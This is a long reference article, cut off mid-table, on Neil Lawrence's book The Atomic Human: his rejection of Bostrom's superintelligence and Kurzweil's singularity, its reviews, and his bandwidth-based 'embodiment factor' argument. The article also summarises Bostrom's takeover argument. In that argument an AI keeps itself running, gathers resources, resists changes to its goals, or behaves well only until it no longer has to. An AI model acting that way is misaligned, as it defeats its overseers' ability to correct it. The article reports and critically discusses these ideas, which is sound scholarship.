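# Neil Lawrence's The Atomic Human and its case against superintelligence

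## What does The Atomic Human say, whom does it answer, and how was it received?

In *The Atomic Human*, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, asks whether there is any part of a human being that machines cannot replace. He thinks there is, and he traces it to a weakness, which is that people can communicate only a small fraction of what they think. Early in the book he rejects two ideas that have done much to shape public fear of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's superintelligence and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's technological singularity. Allen Lane published the book in Britain in June 2024, and PublicAffairs published it in the United States that September.

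Lawrence began as an engineer on oil rigs, measuring the properties of rock. The geologists he worked with could turn his measurements into a vivid picture of the formations below, and he took up machine learning to find out whether a machine could have that expertise. He became a professor at Sheffield, spent three years as a director of machine learning at Amazon, where he worked on the supply chain, and returned to academia in 2019, according to MCTD's *Book Launch* (2024), an event notice from Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. He is Cambridge's first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, a post funded by DeepMind, which Google owns. DeepMind's stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Lawrence writes in his prologue that this slogan makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks of intelligence as a riddle whose wording may mislead.

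### The position Lawrence opposes

The idea of a machine that outthinks everyone goes back at least to I. J. (Jack) Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

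Kurzweil popularized a similar idea called the singularity. Lawrence describes it as the moment when machines become clever enough to design themselves, after which each generation is more intelligent than the last and humans lose control of the process. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, which he expects around 2045, and he thinks people will merge with their machines.

Bostrom, then a professor at Oxford, turned the idea into a systematic argument about danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). He counts a mind as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't specify how the mind came about, so a machine could meet it after fifty years of slow engineering, without an intelligence explosion. It also doesn't depend on a theory of what intelligence is. Lawrence remarks that Bostrom "finesses" that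 problem by defining only the extreme case.

From the definition to human extinction takes several more steps, and a reader needs them all to judge what Lawrence's objections would knock out.

1. Machines can become superintelligent. Bostrom describes several routes, including better software and the emulation of a whole human brain on a computer.
2. Once machines are about as good at AI research as their makers, progress could speed up sharply, perhaps taking months or days where people would have needed decades.
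3. Whoever gets there first might gain a lead that no rival could close, so that a single system could end up settling the future for everyone.
4. Intelligence does not bring good aims with it. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.
5. Nearly any final goal gives a capable machine reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and stop people from altering the goal.

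Bostrom adds that people would struggle to write down a goal they would be happy to see a machine pursue to the limit, and that a machine that understood its situation might behave well only until it no longer had to. In one of his examples, a machine has the goal of making a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has finished, so it keeps making them in case it has miscounted, without malice towards anyone.

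Bostrom still thinks superintelligence is possible and dangerous, but his recent papers are about how to build it and when. In 2025 he proposed a model in which companies developing human-level AI would let investors around the world buy shares, under stronger corporate and government oversight. In 2026 he compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and argued that people now alive could have good reason to accept even a high chance of catastrophe.

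### From the 2016 essay to the book

Lawrence's disagreement with Bostrom predates the book by eight years. On 9 May 2016 he posted a long essay about *Superintelligence* on his blog, as part of a series on the future of AI. He welcomed philosophers to the debate and admired Bostrom's attempt to look thirty or more years ahead. But he found many of Bostrom's arguments irrelevant, and he worried that they would draw attention away from the harm computers could already do with personal data.

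Lawrence's first complaint was that Bostrom had never defined intelligence. Lawrence defined it as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. He also said that Bostrom ignored how differently people and machines communicate, made too little of uncertainty, and imagined machines that were brilliant at everything yet foolish about their goals. He thought Bostrom was inconsistent about the brain, too. Bostrom held that engineers might copy a whole brain into a computer before anyone understood intelligence, but dismissed direct links between brains and computers as too difficult. Lawrence expected the links to come long before the copy, because patients with spinal injuries need them now and because anyone copying a brain would first have to know which parts of its biology matter.

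Lawrence also objected to Bostrom's advice on which lines of research to speed up and which to hold back. As a working researcher, he thought Bostrom had misunderstood the nature of the work. He compared AI research to the voyage of Columbus, who set off for Asia, hit a continent he did not know about and died without realising it. A planner cannot easily slow down one line of research if nobody can say where any of them lead. This is a stronger argument against detailed plans drawn up decades ahead than against worry, since researchers who do not know what they will find have no special reason to expect it to be harmless.

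In the essay, Lawrence conceded that machines would probably end up a long way ahead of people. He wrote that they were already far ahead in some areas, such as weather prediction, and he did not find that unimaginable. But he disputed the idea of a mind beyond all comprehension that beats humans at everything. This is a smaller disagreement than the tone of the later book suggests.

The other side did respond. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studied the dangers of superintelligence, told Lawrence that his definition of intelligence was too loose, as did another reader, Michael Tetelman. Lawrence agreed and added the words about a given task. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, then invited him to give a seminar and discuss his objections, and he linked the recording from the essay.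 (Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, two months before Lawrence's book came out.)

Bostrom is the subject of the whole essay, but in the book he gets a few pages of the first chapter. Lawrence introduces *Superintelligence* as one of the books that were shaping the conversation when strangers at parties began to take an interest in his job. He quotes its definition of superintelligence, credits the idea to Good, describes the singularity and concludes, "I think this is hooey." He objects that both ideas treat intelligence as a quality with only one dimension. He adds that Bostrom and Kurzweil confuse the intelligence of a decision, which someone who knows the context might be able to rank, with the notion of an intelligent entity. He thinks the singularity has already happened, to the extent that it ever will, because engineers have long used each generation of machines to build the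 next. This is a less dramatic event than the one Good described, in which the machines do the designing.

The science writer Brian Clegg interviewed Lawrence by email soon after publication, for popsciencebooks' *Neil Lawrence* (2024). Lawrence told him that the book was an edited version of himself, more coherent and with his "more polemic instincts" tempered, though it still uses the word "hooey".

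### The thesis and the stories

The title comes from the Greek philosopher Democritus, who imagined cutting a piece of matter again and again until he reached a piece that could not be divided. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". Lawrence applies this idea to people. Machines have taken over weaving and harvesting, and now they are taking over mental work. He asks whether some part of us will remain if each new machine cuts away another human ability, or whether the human will disappear altogether. He calls that last part, if there is one, the atomic human.

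He locates it in what people cannot do. Human intelligence is locked in, he says, because a person can share so little of what the brain computes. His example is Jean-Dominique Bauby, the French magazine editor who, after a stroke, wrote a memoir by blinking one eyelid to pick out letters. Because people cannot read one another's thoughts, they spend much of their mental effort guessing at them, and they rely on culture and shared experience to fill the gaps. In the interview with popsciencebooks, Lawrence said the book's core theme is the "shared jeopardy" of human society. He suggested that a taxi driver who parks illegally to drop off a passenger gets away with it but a driverless car would not, because people will never indulge a machine that does not share their risks.

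Lawrence's worries are more immediate than any of Bostrom's. They include the companies that gather personal data, the software he calls System Zero, which uses such data to steer people without their noticing, and the professional who relies on a machine for most of a job and gets worse at the rest. He also attacks what he calls the great AI fallacy, the belief that AI, unlike all earlier automation, will adapt to people instead of making people adapt to it. He concludes that the computer should never be more than a tool. Judging by the first chapter, he is not hostile to the technology. He calls himself an optimist about AI and praises work at Makerere University in Uganda, where researchers use cheap smartphones to monitor disease and crops.

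Lawrence makes this case mostly by telling stories. The prologue opens in December 2013, in a casino penthouse by Lake Tahoe, where Mark Zuckerberg was launching Facebook's AI laboratory. Lawrence suspected that Zuckerberg believed he was buying "a smarter human". The first chapter presents Michelangelo's God and the Terminator as two pictures of an unfamiliar intelligence in a human body. The second starts with Lawrence's grandfather, a military engineer waiting in Hampshire for the invasion of Normandy, and moves to General Eisenhower, who had to order the invasion on fragmentary information. Lawrence compares Eisenhower with Jeff Bezos at Amazon. Both men led organisations too large for them to command directly, and could decide only the questions their subordinates chose to bring them. Later chapters discuss James Watt's steam governor, the Apollo landings and a disastrous drug trial.

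Lawrence writes that words alone carry so little that he has to draw on stories the reader already knows to get an idea across. If he is right about human communication, a book of stories is the way to reach people, but this one didn't work for many reviewers.

### What reviewers made of the writing

Clegg gave the book four stars out of five in his own review, popsciencebooks' *The Atomic Human*, but much of the review was critical. He found the book far too long and badly in need of order, and wrote that it was to popular science what a James Joyce novel is to a readable one. Lawrence replied on his website that he was unsure whether to take the comparison with Joyce as a compliment. He said he had chosen and mixed the stories deliberately. He thought too many books tell readers how AI works and what will happen, a style that suits settled subjects such as how stars form, and he wanted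 readers to feel confident enough to bring their own thinking. This is a fair account of his purpose, but it does not really answer the complaint, because readers who cannot follow the book are poorly placed to contribute anything.

An anonymous reviewer in Publishers Weekly called *The Atomic Human* a "muddled inquiry". The reviewer said that Lawrence spent a whole chapter on a drug trial to make the simple point that people should be wary of algorithms they do not understand, and that the propulsion of the European squid seemed to have little to do with AI. Bryan Appleyard, in *What will remain of us if the machines take over* for Engelsberg Ideas, was also irritated at first, because the book moved on to the Battle of Kursk just as he was starting to understand the immune system. By the end he thought it all made sense, and he called the book astonishing.

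The warmest review came from Kyunghyun Cho, a fellow machine-learning researcher, whose *The Atomic Human by Neil Lawrence* calls the book a "masterfully written popular science book". Cho never much liked science fiction and, like Lawrence, came to AI looking for a tool. He sees one theme connecting the book's digressions, the inevitability of uncertainty, and reads Lawrence as treating intelligence as a way of coping with it. But he warns that readers who daydream for a moment will have to go back several paragraphs, and admits that he did not pay full attention himself.

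Adam Rutherford, the geneticist and broadcaster, reviewed the book for the *Guardian* and objected to the early appearance of the Terminator and to the shortage of diverse voices, especially women's. Lawrence found the review slightly odd. He pointed out that Rutherford had mentioned the Terminator in his own first line and that both of them thought the image unhelpful; the book tries to explain why people use it. He thought a scan of the index did not do justice to what he had attempted on diversity, but he accepted that he could have done better and took some of the blame for a misleading line in a press release he had signed off. The Cambridge physicist Athene Donald (2025), in *Atomic Human*, sided with Rutherford. She had learned a lot from the book and found its many characters frustrating, but she admitted that she had not noticed women were nearly absent from it until she read his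 review.

### What they made of the argument

Of the book's ideas, reviewers most praised the one that people think far more than they can say. Clegg had "never seen it put better", and Matthew Syed wrote in the *Sunday Times* that the insight had gripped him. Syed took the book's conclusion to be that AI will never reach the essence of being human, whether or not it turns out to threaten the species. That reading leaves Bostrom's question open, because a machine might lack everything that makes a person a person and still be dangerous.

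Clegg also thought Democritus was the wrong comparison and preferred the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. Such a god shrinks with every discovery, and the human core will shrink too if it is only what machines cannot do yet. Nothing guarantees that the slicing will end at an indivisible piece, and physicists did eventually split the atom. Lawrence therefore needs a reason why the cutting must stop. His reason is that the core consists of limits and vulnerabilities, which a machine does not have and so cannot take over.

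Norman Lewis disputes that reason in *Will AI redefine what it means to be human*, written for the online magazine *Spiked*. He objects to any account of people that starts from their limitations. Humans fly because they built machines to do what their bodies could not, and he thinks they are now building machines that begin to solve the problem of limited communication. He says Lawrence does not address this. Lawrence does in part, because his first chapter describes how the printing press removed a blockage on the flow of ideas. But printing let a writer reach more readers without letting anyone write or read much faster, so the limit that interests Lawrence remained. Lewis is more convincing on another point, that it is odd to define humans by their constraints when they have a long record of getting around them.

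Several critics wanted Lawrence to say what should be done next. Clegg agreed that machines should not make life-changing decisions unchecked, but could not see how Lawrence meant to prevent it. When Clegg raised this in their interview, Lawrence conceded that society could probably not fully enforce human supervision. He pointed to European data-protection law, which already tries to, and said he was more troubled that the principle was not central to the debate. In The Spectator Australia's *AI is both liberating and enslaving us* (2024), Stuart Jeffries thought the book one of the best yet written on AI, but noted that Lawrence seems to want to reduce the technology companies' power and "doesn't suggest how". The Publishers Weekly reviewer found it hard to tell where Lawrence stood, since he calls himself an optimist while accusing companies of releasing software that nobody can control.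 That criticism seems unfair, because a person can be hopeful about a tool and still be alarmed by the people selling it.

The shorter reviews were mostly favorable. Andrew Robinson, in *Nature*, called the book demanding but fascinating. Michael Luca, in the *Wall Street Journal*, took from it the hope that people could still shape how AI affects society. The *Kirkus Reviews* reviewer was glad that Lawrence avoids presenting AI as either a cure for everything or an existential threat. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* took its message to be that we should ignore the doomsayers because human intelligence still has many strengths.

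### Who examined the case against Bostrom?

Very few reviewers examined Lawrence's case against superintelligence. Clegg, Lewis, Cho, Appleyard, Jeffries, Donald and the *Publishers Weekly* reviewer do not mention Bostrom. Cho comes close when he remarks that nobody has defined an absolute level of intelligence well enough for the phrase to mean much, which is also Lawrence's objection. Lewis calls the idea that machines will come to dominate people "risible" and attributes it to a culture of lowered expectations. That might explain why people believe the idea, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

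Fred Skulthorp, in *The Critic*, did pick out the attack on Bostrom and Kurzweil. He enjoyed it, quoted the charge that they confuse an intelligent decision with an intelligent entity, and thought Lawrence was at his best when deflating such figures. He did not consider how either man might reply. Alex Wilkins (2024), reviewing four new books on AI for *New Scientist*, had both sides in front of him, since Bostrom and Kurzweil had also published that year. He advised readers to listen to experts such as Lawrence and not succumb to "fantastical visions of the future", which is a judgement about whom to trust more than about any step in the argument.

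The fullest report comes from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. Its reviewer describes Lawrence's dismissal of both superintelligence and ultraintelligence, but credits the prediction of a singularity to Bostrom, whereas Lawrence credits Kurzweil. The review also includes, as part of Lawrence's case, his joke that none of the systems he has built "has expressed any ill will towards me". The joke counters the fear of a hostile machine like the Terminator, but not Bostrom's argument, since his paperclip machine has no ill will to express. Bostrom was also not writing about systems like Lawrence's supply-chain program at Amazon.

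No response to the book was found on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people examine arguments about superintelligence at length and in technical detail. People who share Bostrom's worry would have been best placed to answer the book, and many of them write on these sites.

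## Does the gap in communication speed make human intelligence irreplaceable?

Lawrence argues that humans have a core that machines cannot take over, and he starts by measuring how much information people and computers can pass on to others. He uses a unit that the American engineer Claude Shannon devised at Bell Labs to work out how much information telephone cables had to carry.

### Bits, Bauby and bandwidth

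Information is measured in bits. If someone tosses a fair coin and tells you the result, you gain one bit, and two tosses give you two. The number of bits doesn't depend on what a message means or whether anyone cares about it. Shannon estimated that an average English word carries about 12 bits. Twelve coin tosses can come out in 4,096 ways, so this is like choosing each word from a list of 4,096 equally likely ones.

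Lawrence compares three rates of communication, or bandwidths. Bauby, blinking out his memoir, needed about two minutes for each word, or 6 bits a minute. A person speaking at an ordinary pace conveys about 2,000. Machines can exchange 60 billion bits a minute, which is 30 million times faster than speech, while speech is only about 300 times faster than Bauby's blinking. Lawrence asks readers to picture the three rates as monthly salaries in dollars. Bauby gets pocket money, the speaker gets a low wage, and the computer gets something like a government's budget.

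The comparison is a little unfair to people. Shannon's figure of 12 bits per word already allows for how predictable English is, but the machine's figure is the full capacity of a link, which might be carrying redundant data. Still, the correction for redundancy would have to be enormous to close a 30-million-fold gap.

### The embodiment factor

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, divides an entity's computing power by its bandwidth and calls the result its embodiment factor. He includes computing power because low bandwidth alone does not show that an entity is locked in, since a stone communicates nothing but also has nothing to communicate.

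Lawrence assumes that a desktop computer makes 10 billion calculations a second and can send a billion bits a second, a ratio of 10 to 1. For the brain, he cites an estimate that a full simulation would need at least 10^18 calculations a second. He cites a maximum of 60 bits a second for talking or reading and rounds it up to 100, which makes the ratio 10^16 to 1. If each calculation produced one bit to report, the computer would need ten seconds to report one second of its work, and the person would need more than 300 million years.

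Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula One engine in a car with bicycle wheels. The driver has immense power but must be very careful when transferring it to the road. He compares the computer to a go-kart, which has a small engine and tyres suited to it.

The weak point in the calculation is the estimate for the brain. In his 2016 essay, Lawrence assumed 10^15 calculations a second and got a factor of 10^13, a thousand times smaller. In the book he compares the brain to the Met Office supercomputer in Exeter. His notes for a talk, *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, list that machine's speed as 16 billion billion calculations a second, hundreds of times faster than the world's fastest computer in his 2017 paper. He probably meant 16 million billion, which would put the human factor somewhere above 10^14. A more fundamental problem is that the computation needed to simulate a thing depends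 on how much detail the simulation includes, and can far exceed what the thing itself computes. For example, simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would keep a supercomputer busy even if the calculator were only adding.

The bandwidth figure has better support. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put human information throughput at about 10 bits a second. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, they got this figure by averaging over tasks such as speaking, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. Their estimate is lower than either of Lawrence's numbers (2,000 bits a minute is 33 a second), so it would make people even more locked in than he claims.

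The figure leaves out some of what people communicate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. For a typist, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. By the same rule, a trembling voice adds nothing to a transcript, though it may tell a listener more than the words do. Lawrence also sets aside visual communication. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. But those signals mostly go to a person's own muscles, and he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing.

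Zheng and Meister apply their figure of 10 bits a second to thinking as well as to speech and movement, which is more awkward for Lawrence. If conscious thought is that slow, people do not have a huge stock of finished thoughts waiting to be expressed. The colour receptors in one eye alone produce over a billion bits a second, and the brain does a lot of processing to reduce such input to the few bits that guide behaviour. Lawrence says in his talk notes that he is counting the neuron firings beneath conscious thought. His factor of 10^16 therefore measures how much hidden processing lies behind each word. Bauby's situation was different, because he knew exactly what he wanted to say but could hardly say it.

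### The same sum for current machines

Lawrence's desktop computer dates from 2017. The sums below apply his formula to current machines and are this reference's own arithmetic.

NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for its Rubin chip lists 4 × 10^15 calculations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training AI. The chip exchanges data with its neighbours at 3.6 terabytes, or about 2.9 × 10^13 bits, a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an embodiment factor of about 140. The factor rises to about 1,700 with the very low-precision arithmetic that companies use to run finished models, and falls to about 1 at the 64-bit precision of traditional scientific computing. These factors double if the 3.6 terabytes include traffic in both directions, but they are still far below the human factor.

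A language model talking to a person is a different case, because it has to use words. Suppose it writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, which is within the range of NVIDIA's charts, and each token carries 10 bits. It then sends 1,000 bits a second, only about 30 times the rate of speech. By a common rule of thumb, a model does two calculations per token for each parameter (a number adjusted in training) that it uses. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would therefore do 10^13 calculations a second for that reader. Dividing by 1,000 bits a second gives a factor of 10^10. If a whole Rubin chip worked for one reader, the factor would be 4 × 10^12.

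| Who is communicating | Calculations per second | Bits per second | Embodiment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer (Lawrence, 2017) | 10^10 | 10^9 | 10 |
| Rubin chip to other chips | 4 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^13 | 140 |
| Language model to one reader | 10^13 | 1,000 | 10^10 |
| Whole Rubin chip to one reader | 4 × 10^15 | 1,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Human (Lawrence, 2016) | 10^15 | 100 | 10^13 |
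| Human (Lawrence, 2017) | 10^18 | 100 | 10^16 |
| Human at Zheng and Meister's rate | 10^18 | 10 | 10^17 |

Lawrence's contrast between people and machines clearly holds when machines communicate with each other. It mostly disappears when a chatbot talks to a person, if we use his 2016 estimate for the brain and give a whole chip to one conversation, because the chatbot also computes a lot and communicates slowly. But the chatbot is only slow when talking to people. Its operators can connect it to other machines at full speed or copy it outright, neither of which is possible with a person.

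### From a narrow channel to a human core

Lawrence needs several more steps to get from this gap to the conclusion that human intelligence is irreplaceable. The steps below combine arguments from the 2017 paper and the book.

1. The hardest thing people deal with every day is other people, who are clever and have goals of their own.
2. Unable to read one another's minds, people have to guess. The 2017 paper describes each of us as directing a private play in which our friends and enemies are the actors. We need a character for ourselves too, since we have to predict our own reactions.
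3. These guesses work because people have a lot of experience in common. Culture adds to that stock, and so does small talk. Lawrence once wondered why his research group spent part of a half-hour meeting discussing the weekend, and concluded that the chat helped them understand one another when they got to work.
4. Computers can simply send one another their data, so they have no need to guess in this way. They also do not share the human condition that makes the guesses accurate.
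5. A machine therefore cannot reproduce the understanding that people have of one another.

Lawrence illustrates this with a scene the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He knows her mother has been seriously ill. He goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realises he knows. Hardly any information has passed between them, yet they have understood each other. Lawrence asks whether the drink would be comforting or spooky if a digital assistant had made it. He says the scene would make no sense with two computers, because one could download itself onto the other and have a permanent companion.

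The first three steps are a plausible account of how human social intelligence arose, though Lawrence offers them as speculation. The last two are less convincing. In 2016 he wrote only that it *might* be impossible to emulate emotional intelligence without also building in the limit on communication. If so, engineers can build it in, since slowing a machine down is easy. They may not even need to. Even if people evolved this skill because they could not share their thoughts, their writing may contain enough traces of it for a machine to learn it. The book describes language models as having absorbed an internet's worth of human writing.

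Lawrence writes in his talk notes that a computer cannot understand the six-word story often credited to Hemingway, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", because it has no model of human life. Today's chatbots can easily explain why the story is sad. Whether they understand it depends on what understanding is, and the bandwidth figures do not help to settle that.

Lawrence has a better argument, based on human vulnerability. In an interview after the book came out, he said that human intelligence is special because people die, lose those close to them, suffer betrayal and can lose their reputations. A machine can describe grief without having anyone to lose. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue similarly in *Glamour muscles* that a body alone does not make a robot embodied in the way living things are, because living things must constantly work to avoid falling apart. A phone can beep as its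 battery runs down, but nothing is at stake for it, because it will work just as well if someone charges it tomorrow.

But Beaulieu and Kriegman treat this as a fact about how engineers build machines now. They think a program that cannot move around might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot. Lawrence makes the much stronger claim that machines will never have human limitations. It is also unclear whether we should want to prove him wrong, since a machine that fought for its own survival would be closer to the one Bostrom fears.

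Lawrence's argument could be read as supporting three conclusions. The first is that machines differ from people, and the figures above leave little doubt about that. The second is that machines cannot be like people. This is true if being like a person means having lived and risked a human life, but much less certain if it means behaving as someone with that life would. The third, which he would need against Bostrom, is that machines cannot outperform people, including at tasks that rely on people's understanding of one another. This does not follow from the first two. A submarine, for example, can travel faster than most fish without being like a fish or having lived as one.

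### A test in persuasion

Persuasion is a good test of whether machines can outperform people, because a persuader has to work out what another person thinks and find words that will change their mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with a human, a persuasive AI or, for comparison, a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for about 15 minutes.

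The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. It beat the elite debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. It beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers from a firm that had once collected for the charity.

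To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. At Shannon's 12 bits a word, the debaters were sending about 7 bits a second, close to Zheng and Meister's figure, and the AI over 3,500. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

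Lawrence was right that the difference in bandwidth matters, but here it favoured the machine. The slowed AI is also a problem for him, because it matched some of the best debaters in the world with roughly the bandwidth of a human writer and none of a human's experience of life. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts, and the AI had a 6-point advantage over those persuaders. This weakens a reply Lawrence might make, that policy debates reward facts while human understanding shows itself in stories and sympathy. In the donation experiment, participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

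This evidence has limits. The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, a very different situation from a couple talking in a kitchen. A friend, a family doctor or someone in the same room might persuade better than any debater. The AI's effect on attitudes also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

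Lawrence already had an explanation for such results in 2017. He wrote that machines can predict people without understanding them because, with enough data, we are very predictable. An algorithm can record what people see and what they then do, and find the pattern without imagining friends and enemies as we do. He expected such predictions to be brittle in unfamiliar situations, and he feared their use in software that steers people, which he calls System Zero. This explanation fits his view that machines are different from us, but it also implies that they can beat us at tasks we use understanding for without having our kind of understanding.

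### Bostrom and Hinton on the same gap

Lawrence's 2016 complaint that Bostrom ignored this gap was not entirely fair. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the advantages a digital mind would have over a brain, several of which concern communication. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second at most, while a computer can send signals at close to the speed of light. Operators can copy a program as often as their hardware allows. The copies can share a single goal, which human organisations struggle to achieve, and they can swap memories and skills as files instead of spending years teaching one another. Lawrence adds the idea that human slowness may have given people abilities of their own, which Bostrom does not consider. But in Bostrom's argument, the gap is one more reason to expect machines to pull ahead.

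Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, came to a similar view late in his career. Hinton argues that what a person knows is stored in the connections of one particular brain and dies with it. People can pass on their knowledge only by producing sentences and hoping that the listener's brain changes in response, which transfers very little at a time. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model, however, can each study different material and then average the changes to their connections, so that every copy learns what the others have learned. Hinton thinks this helps explain how a model with far fewer connections than a brain can know far more than any one person.

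Lawrence had noticed the same ability. His two computers in the hot-drink scene could copy themselves onto each other, and to him this showed how much they were missing. In the 2017 paper he even says that machines are already overtaking people in many tasks because they communicate so efficiently. He and Hinton agree on the facts to a surprising degree, but Lawrence asks what makes people valuable, while Hinton asks which kind of mind is likely to end up in control. Lawrence finds that value in the effort people have to make to communicate with one another, and someone could accept his answer in full and still be as worried as Hinton is.

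Fast sharing means that whatever one copy of a machine learns, good or bad, can quickly reach the rest, but it does not make the machines hostile. Bostrom's argument for catastrophe still depends on his separate claims about goals, and on machines having abilities broad enough to count as superintelligent.

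## Can intelligence be ranked on a single scale?

Lawrence doubts that any machine could be "superintelligent", because he does not believe intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Some people who fear superintelligence do picture intelligence that way. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described a diagram he often drew in lectures on the singularity. He first drew a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then redrew it on a much longer scale, where the two stand almost side by side, and remarked that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart.

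Lawrence makes three connected claims against the idea of a single scale: intelligence has many dimensions, different intelligences cannot be put in order, and people who can rank decisions should not assume they can rank the entities that make them.

### Cards, vans and decisions

Lawrence compares intelligence to Top Trumps, a British children's card game. Each card describes something, such as a car, and gives figures for features such as speed and weight. One player chooses a category, and the card with the best figure wins. A Ferrari beats a Ford Transit van on speed but loses on load, so which vehicle is better depends on what someone wants to move.

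He uses the same idea to mock artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can do nearly any mental task a person can. In *AGI*, an episode of the podcast TechFirst, he asked Koetsier what an "artificial general vehicle" would look like. A spy plane can outrun Soviet missiles, but a bicycle may be better for someone who wants to get fit on the way to work. He told Phelan in a 2025 *Monocle* interview, *AI is not our enemy*, that no vehicle is right for both going to the shop at the end of the road and travelling to New York, and that AGI is "an absurd notion" for the same reason.

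Lawrence accepts that intelligence has general principles, just as many vehicles have wheels and engines, but he rejects the idea that it can be ranked on a single scale. In the podcast, he traced that idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who introduced the term "general intelligence", and to the eugenicist Francis Galton, who thought of intelligence as something like height. This ugly history is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across many mental tests. The pattern doesn't prove that a single quantity underlies it, but it fits poorly with the comparison to vehicles. If minds differed the way Ferraris and vans do, we would expect people who are good at one thing to be worse at another.

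Lawrence claims that relations between intelligences are intransitive, as in rock, paper, scissors, where A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C beats A. He told Koetsier that some people are better planners and others better improvisers. Which of them wins depends on how much uncertainty the task involves, and they have to choose their approach before they know that. His example shows that the winner can change with the task, but it doesn't show intransitivity, which requires at least three contestants.

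The claim about decisions and entities depends on Lawrence's 2016 definition of intelligence as using information to take decisions that save energy in a given task. He called it a pocketknife definition, portable and useful for several jobs. By this definition, a driver who checks the traffic report and avoids a jam makes a more intelligent decision than one who sits in it, because she burns less fuel.

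The words about a given task, which Bensinger and Tetelman prompted, are essential, because without them a man who stayed in bed all day would count as highly intelligent for saving so much energy. They make intelligence a property of a decision, judged against a goal. Comparing two routes to the airport is easy, but comparing two drivers is harder, because each will make thousands of journeys, and one may be better in cities and the other on ice. Lawrence thinks Bostrom and Kurzweil skip this difficulty when they move from intelligent decisions to an intelligent entity.

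Even the boundaries of an entity can be unclear. On holiday in southern Italy, Lawrence's mother-in-law watched the ants invading their house and remarked on how intelligent they were. He thought that was true of the colony but not of any one ant, which he could easily fool.

In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who holds a similar view. Crane says "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational", which we apply to thoughts and actions according to context. He thinks intelligence has no hidden nature for engineers to discover and copy. He says there is no scale with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and concludes that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

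That conclusion goes too far. "Good chess player" is also a term of evaluation, and machines overtook every human at chess without anyone discovering the hidden nature of good play. Chess also shows how we can go from judging decisions to ranking the entities that make them. A single move can be good or bad, but ratings based on many games predict fairly well who will win the next one. Lawrence's own definition allows a similar rating, since anyone could add up the energy that a person's decisions save over a list of tasks. He could reply that nobody has agreed on the list. The argument for fearing superintelligence would then require a machine that comes out ahead whichever list we choose.

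### A cycle that still has a winner

Three imaginary cards illustrate such a machine. Each has scores in three categories, and in this version of the game the card that wins more categories wins the round. Card A scores (3, 2, 1), card B (2, 1, 3) and card C (1, 3, 2).

Card A beats card B in the first two categories and loses the third. B beats C in the first and third. C beats A in the second and third. The three cards form a cycle, so no ranking of them matches the results.

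If we add a card D that scores (4, 4, 4), it dominates the other three, meaning it beats them in every category, even though the game still has three dimensions and the other cards still form a cycle. The table gives each card's average, first with all categories counting equally and then with one counting for half and the other two for a quarter each.

| Card | Scores | Equal weights | First category counts half | Second category counts half |
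|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
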